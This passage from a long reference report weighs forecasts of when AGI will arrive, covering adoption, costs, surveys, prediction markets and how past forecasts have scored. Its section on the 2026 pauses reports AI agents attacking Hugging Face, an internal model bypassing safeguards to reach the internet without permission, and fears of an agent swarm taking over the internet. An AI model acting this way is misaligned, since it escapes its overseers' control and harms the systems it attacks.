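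How long AGI would take depends mostly on how many discoveries are missing. The paper's history of the field names three major advances. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came in 2017. Prompting models to reason step by step followed in 2022, and o1 and o3, the first models to show that reasoning systems could solve unfamiliar puzzles, came in 2024. The average gap between these advances is three and a half years. If only continual learning is missing, it would arrive in about three and a half years at that pace. If world models, reliable generalisation and continual learning each need a separate discovery, and researchers find them one after another, AGI would be more than ten years away. However, three advances chosen in hindsight are too few to give a reliable rate, and the field now has far more researchers and computing power than in 2017.

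AI might also help find the methods it lacks. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If it did the same for this kind of research, work that would have taken three and a half years would take about two, and work that would have taken ten years would take about six. The speedup may be smaller for discovering a new method, because that begins with an idea, and OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind their latest models.

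## Slow adoption, running costs and deliberate pauses

Slow adoption could delay AI's effects even if no further discovery is needed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that those effects will take decades, however fast researchers improve the underlying methods. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually.

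### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and adoption spreads through the economy. A sudden advance in invention doesn't remove the limits on the later stages.

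Safety is one of those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are harder to test. The health-software company Epic had a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied on doctors having already spotted the illness.

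Organisations also take time to change. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The benefits did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

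Even building a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each version had to be safe enough to go on the road and collect data for the next.

All this concerns AI's effects, so it is compatible with very fast progress in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might improve its own methods without limit, but think automated research is more likely to increase gradually.

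### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. That finding shows that AI spreads easily, though a doctor who consults ChatGPT once a month counts the same in the 76% as one who relies on it all day.

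The group's stronger argument is that its forecast requires only a few early adopters, above all the AI companies. These companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and already use it in their own research. The group expects any superintelligence this research produces to help remove barriers elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The group also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. Some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so it argues that AI's slow learning may be a weakness that research can fix.

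In November 2025 Asterisk published the two sides' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. They thought AI might beat experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Both sides said that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that developers should be more open.

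They still disagreed about whether strong AGI could be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need feedback from real use, which takes time, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

One of the eleven points no longer holds. Both sides expected strong AGI no earlier than 2029, but the AI Futures Project now gives top-expert-dominating AI roughly even odds before 2028. The prediction that AI might soon master certain benchmarks is coming true early. GPT-6.2 has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests listed.

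### Erdil's case for twenty years

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, also forecast a late date, but for different reasons. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for AI that can do all remote work, and a 30% chance of it arriving within 10 years. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil had given a longer median of 40 years for automating 99% of remote jobs, compared with Cotra's 13 and Kokotajlo's 4.

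Erdil thinks progress in coding is a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks that require an agent to act. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that involves images, long histories and messy surroundings, because the human brain is efficient at that work.

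He prefers to extrapolate revenue. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his estimate, $20 trillion worldwide. He uses Nvidia's revenue as a measure of spending on AI and asks when it would reach $20 trillion a year. In early 2025, that was about seven doublings away. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Growth rate after each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
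|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 years |
| Falls by 30% | 26 years |
| Falls by half (revenue rises in a straight line) | 127 years |

Erdil thinks the middle case is the most plausible. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Erdil also expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces, which he puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. By that measure, all of Nvidia's data-center chips at the end of 2024 had the capacity of about four million brains. Matching the world's eight billion people would take 2,000 times as much. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, this would take about eight years, close to the seven or eight that Erdil gets by extending Nvidia's revenue without a slowdown. Both arguments therefore imply a wait of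 decades only if growth slows a great deal.

The reply is that AI could start an intelligence explosion by replacing only the thousands of researchers at AI companies, not eight billion people. Erdil answers that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that extra researchers would soon run short of chips and data. He gave a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the supply of chips at most doubled. He thought such a speedup would be about as likely as not if all his arguments failed. These figures imply roughly 80% confidence that at least one argument holds, which is high for arguments he called "not very strong".

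METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, which is far short of a tenfold speedup, and Anthropic was adding chips quickly at the time. But Erdil had not expected algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right about how much of the speedup came from AI, that expectation was wrong for at least one company.

### Adoption and revenue in 2026

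Figures from 2026 support each view on a different measure.

| Measure | Change | Closest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% in eight months | Normal technology |
| Firms reporting any effect on earnings | Flat at 37% | Normal technology |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate | Over $20 billion in 2025 to over $40 billion by August 2026 | AI Futures Project |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | Doubled in a year to $96.2 billion | Erdil's case without a slowdown |

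The first row comes from the US Census Bureau's survey, as reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI by about 2031. The second row comes from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, which also found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The largest companies are therefore moving faster than average, although few additional ones see a result in their accounts.

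AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. The growth rate that the AI Futures Project assumed in December 2025 implies annual revenue of about $46 billion by the end of July 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by then. Revenue can grow this fast while the number of firms using AI rises by only about a fifth if existing customers spend far more, or if much of the growth comes from consumers and foreign firms. The revenue growth is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly.

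Erdil chose Nvidia's revenue as his measure, so it is the fairest test of his argument. According to Fortune, it had reached an annual rate of about $385 billion by July 2026. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in about 2032, which matches his extrapolation without a slowdown. His 20-year median assumes a slowdown that has not begun, though one year is too short to rule it out.

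Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such tests because people often give to charity willingly.

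None of these measures tests the AI Futures Project's main claim, which concerns research inside a few companies.

### What AI costs to run

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. But getting the best available result often costs more than it did a year earlier, because reasoning models and agents do far more computation for each answer. Toby Ord argues that longer time horizons may therefore partly reflect bigger budgets, and that agents may at first be too expensive to use on the longest tasks they can complete.

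These claims are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent needs $10,000 of computing for a task that a person does for $2,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the agent becomes cheaper than the person in about eight months. If it falls threefold a year, that takes about 18 months. Running costs can therefore delay wide use of a new ability by a year or two, but they can't easily explain a delay of decades unless prices stop falling.

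Ord's point matters more for forecasts about the leading AI companies, which use the best agents while they are still expensive. At customer prices and October's rate of use, the AI used by the median OpenAI researcher would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days. A leading AI company can afford that for a few thousand researchers long before ordinary firms can afford it for their staff.

Training, research and free use cost Anthropic more than serving its paying customers. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on use that brought in revenue, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, about 80% more than earlier forecasts. Lenders have also become more cautious. The extra interest they charge for the risk of lending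 to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose by more than five percentage points in three months. If investors stopped covering such losses, training compute would grow more slowly, and forecasts that rely on its growth would need later dates.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it again delayed training its most powerful models, because an internal model had bypassed safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI has said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it had GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the interruptions did not hold it back for long.

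In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive then called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now thought "an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

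Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Companies can't easily act without governments, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

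On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own, postponing pretraining of its next leading model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the delay would grow if safety work had not progressed enough by then. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, while smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

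Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants a federal law that includes limits on AI improving itself. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and that its safety standards are woefully inadequate. A slower pace could also suit the companies commercially, since each new model costs more to train than the last.

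At the start of December 2026, no American law required any of this. Calls for restrictions were growing in Washington, where the balance of power was about to shift, but the president remained opposed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips for new models, also rejected the case for slowing down.

### What a pause does to a forecast

In the simplest case, a pause stops all progress for a year, and progress then resumes at its old pace. Every forecast date after the start of the pause moves one year later. The next table applies this to the invented forecast from the beginning of this reference, with a pause lasting all of 2027.

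| Chance of arrival by the end of | No pause | 30% chance of a pause | Certain pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 26% | 21% | 8% |
| 2028 | 38% | 34% | 26% |
| 2029 | 47% | 44% | 38% |
| 2030 | 54% | 52% | 47% |
| 2031 | 58% | 57% | 54% |

If a pause is certain, the median moves from 2030 to 2031. A 30% chance of a pause lowers the probability for 2027 but leaves the median in 2030. The chance of a pause therefore matters most for forecasters who expect AGI very soon, because much of their probability falls in the year a pause would remove.

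A real pause would probably delay the milestone by less than the length of the pause. If research continued at half speed, a one-year pause would delay it by only six months. The stock of chips would also keep growing, so progress could be faster afterwards. If only the leading company stopped, a rival three months behind could reach the milestone just three months later than the leader would have. A pause would therefore have to cover every company near the front to push a forecast back by close to a year.

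Anthropic's own delay is much shorter. The calculation based on research taste gave August 2027 as the date for a superhuman AI researcher, and a six-week delay would move that to about the end of September.

A compulsory waiting period could matter more, because it would apply to every generation of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei suggests that the law begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Suppose each generation takes six months and can't begin until the wait is over. Anthropic's 14 days would lengthen each generation by 8%, and the proposed law would lengthen it by 33% to 49%. A milestone 11 months away would be about 12 months away under Anthropic's rule and 15 to 16 under the law. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the older models while they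 waited.

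## Surveys, forecasting panels and the record of past forecasts

Most of the dates discussed so far come from a small circle of people who study AI timelines closely. Surveys and forecasting panels ask hundreds or thousands of people, and their median dates are mostly later, ranging from 2027 to the end of the century depending on the group and the exact question. Some of their predictions are now old enough to check, and most of those about test scores underestimated how fast scores would rise.

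### One survey, two dates 56 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its questions have hardly changed, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance of each at 50%, assuming science continues without disruption.

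| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people could also do every job. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in the latest survey it comes 56 years later, in 2098 rather than 2042. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), though the different definitions and wordings probably contribute. People asked about occupations may think of particular jobs, such as surgery, and of more obstacles. Someone who quotes either date is reporting the survey correctly.

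The wording of the question also affects forecasts for 2027. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, but they gave full automation a 10% chance only by 2037.

Even the answer to a single question depends on how the analyst combines the replies. Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that the analyst must fit a curve to each person's points and then merge the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 5%, 20% and 80%. The mean is 35%, but the median is 20%. Adamczewski prefers to report a range, and for AI that could do all human work he gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

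Researchers' forecasts for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence have moved steadily earlier. In 2016 they expected it in 45 years, and by the end of 2024 they expected it in 18. The passage of time accounts for only eight years of that 27-year drop. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval.

It is harder to say whom these researchers represent. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the December 2024 survey, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and got a response rate of about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic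 about their own field. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. When they answered, the respondents had not seen METR's time-horizon graph or most of the reasoning models.

### Doubts about present methods

The scientific society AAAI (2025) asked its survey respondents about methods instead of dates. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Twenty-four researchers worked on the accompanying report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*), when reasoning models were still new.

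Critics of short timelines often cite the 76%, but a small poll from October 2026 shows that some researchers think AGI requires a new discovery and still expect it soon. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, or 66% in total. But 52% said it requires a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% and 52% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the researchers must have given both kinds of answer.

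The poll is too small and informal to establish what the field thinks, but it shows how widely the meaning of "AGI" now varies. More than a fifth of these researchers think AGI has already arrived, while others expect it in the 2040s.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) puts questions every month to a fixed panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which included AGI. FRI's definition has three parts:

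- The AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.
- It is on sale.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such AI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

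Multiplying the experts' two medians gives an unconditional chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that its own AGI milestone, AI better than top experts, will be reached before 2028. Its definition requires more ability than FRI's, so the difference in ability can't explain why its date is three decades earlier. FRI's definition also has requirements about price and sale, but these could account for a few years of the gap at most if running costs keep falling as they have.

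The panel's answers about METR's time horizon help explain the difference. When the survey began, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's original trend. But the median expert gave only a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so reaching eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean each doubling took more than three years. Some panelists may have doubted that METR could keep measuring such long tasks. Otherwise, these medians imply that progress will slow sharply just after the period the panel was asked to predict in detail.

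METR tested a preview of Claude Mythos while the survey was still open and estimated an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. By 8 May, the best model had almost reached the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) often asks panelists to predict what the panel will later conclude. This avoids having to define every term, but the answers are easy to misread. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would judge each description the closest match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected about a quarter of the panel to choose rapid.

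A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize) by 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance, the most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

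### Metaculus and its criteria

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In the early wording, preserved in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind needed for the Loebner Silver Prize
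- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

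The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires an AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and sound. The system must also be able to use a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, according to a copy of the criteria published by Mantic, a forecasting company. It must also score highly on academic questions and programming problems.

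| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The dates moved later for about a year and then much earlier within three months, similar to the AI Futures Project's dates. All of them predate METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

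By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the question on weakly general AI would resolve to a date before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This is possible because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly describes a qualifying system, even if the judges decide later. Many forecasters evidently thought that existing AI might already meet the criteria but that nobody had shown it. Developers have little reason to stage an old-fashioned Turing test or limit how many SAT exams a model sees in training, as the criteria require.

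The robotics requirement in the Metaculus question on general AI also affects its date. Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence to follow weakly general AI after a median of 28 months. Adding that to their median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before their date for the first general AI system. The comparison is rough, because adding two medians doesn't necessarily give the median date for superintelligence, and fewer people answered that question. But the order makes sense if AI can surpass all humans at thinking before it can assemble a toy car, as the general AI question requires. A forecast of AI that automates AI research has no such requirement, so the Metaculus date for general AI is a poor check on it.

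### Dates from the companies

The heads of the leading companies give earlier dates than any of these groups. By April 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in the scenario's introduction. Anthropic gave the most specific forecast. It told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities equal to a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027.

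In a late 2025 Redwood Research post that put this at 6%, Ryan Greenblatt made the prediction testable. He interprets "powerful AI" as AI that can do AI research, the remote part of scientific research at most companies, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, all with virtually no human help. If AI obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as wrong.

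Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving on time and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. A miss would be weak evidence against Anthropic's view, because it is only 1.9 times as likely under his forecast as under Anthropic's (94% compared with 50%). An on-time arrival would be much stronger evidence against his view, because it is more than eight times as likely under Anthropic's forecast as under his (50% compared with 6%).

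Greenblatt also worked out that, if Anthropic was right, by September 2026 AI should have made research engineers about five times as fast and should usually have completed engineering tasks that take a person many months. Anthropic's staff claim speedups of that size and more. But OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, so at least at OpenAI, AI was nowhere near working alone for months. That result is closer to Greenblatt's own forecast for early 2027, which was a twofold speedup and success on most day-long tasks. He was too cautious about test tasks, though, extrapolating METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR now puts it at about a working week.

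In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Because OpenAI judges its own targets, it can decide how often the AI has to succeed, so its announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

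These companies benefit when people believe such forecasts, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise money more easily, attract better staff and get more attention from governments. This is a reason to check their predictions, but it doesn't make the predictions false. The companies also see unreleased models and internal research that outsiders don't. Some skeptics have commercial interests too. Yann LeCun, for example, runs a company built on a rival approach.

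### Scoring the forecasts

In the best-known check of past forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, that experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

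The table combines his figures with an older forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
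| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
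| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet validated |

Todd's predictions for the two test scores were well above the panel's average but still far too low. He says that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misjudged how scores rise. When a model's score is low, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores on a benchmark can stay low for years and then rise quickly.

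He was furthest off on mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this importance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

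Todd's ranking of the groups is less secure than his finding that nearly everyone expected progress to be slower than it was. On FRI's spring 2026 questions, superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and an eight-hour horizon. In the 2022 tournament, the experts put almost four times as much probability on the Olympiad result as the superforecasters, but both groups thought it very unlikely.

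The company leaders also look worse when graded more strictly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by early September and counted only one, the Olympiad medal, as correct. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger grades a forecast that comes true six months late the same as one that never does, while Todd gives credit for being nearly right. It also selects the boldest claims, which fail more often.

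When Anthropic wrote to the White House predicting powerful AI by early 2027, that date was two years away. Under Todd's rule, the wait would be two to six years, so powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. But the rule comes from much shorter forecasts, and nobody knows whether delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace its own scenario had predicted, and it has since raised that estimate. Todd, relying on the August update by Lifland and colleagues, puts the pace at 70–90% of the prediction, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined.

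An average like this combines measures that have moved at different speeds. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion. Naam finds that AI is behind the scenario on the length of real research tasks it can complete reliably. The grade therefore depends partly on which measures the grader includes and how they are weighted.

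The grades so far cover the part of the scenario that mostly extends existing trends. Its most disputed claims are about what happens from March 2027, when AI takes over coding and then research. A forecaster could get 2025 and 2026 right by extending those trends and still be wrong about whether progress then accelerates. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress is the first evidence on that question. If METR is right, the acceleration is ahead of the scenario's schedule.

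### From test scores to AGI dates

Faster progress on benchmarks than forecasters expected probably doesn't justify moving their AGI dates forward in proportion. If benchmarks have improved twice as fast as FRI's experts expected, halving the 24 years they expected AGI to take would move their date from 2050 to 2038. But their AGI forecast presumably also depended on abilities that benchmarks hardly measure, such as working reliably in every non-physical occupation. Forecasts of slow change have been more accurate about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

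Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to AGI at all. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this problem for AI forecasting systems, which now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. In a test about a year earlier, FRI found that such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what happens if some other event occurs first. Most AGI forecasts are also conditional, and they cover decades rather than months. The people who make them have had almost no chance to learn from their mistakes.

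The misses in the table are also not fully independent. Better training for reasoning models helps to explain the results in mathematics, programming and task length, and revenue grew partly because the models improved at those things. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gave a 30% chance that the faster trend would last, and made five predictions that would all be too low if it did. If the five were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400, and five misses would suggest poor forecasting. But all five depend on whether the trend lasts, so the chance of missing them all is 30%, the same as the chance of missing any one of them.

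The same caution applies to people who have since moved their dates earlier. Mother Jones calls METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind the alarm of November 2026. If ten forecasters revise their dates after reading the same report, their revisions still reflect only one piece of evidence.
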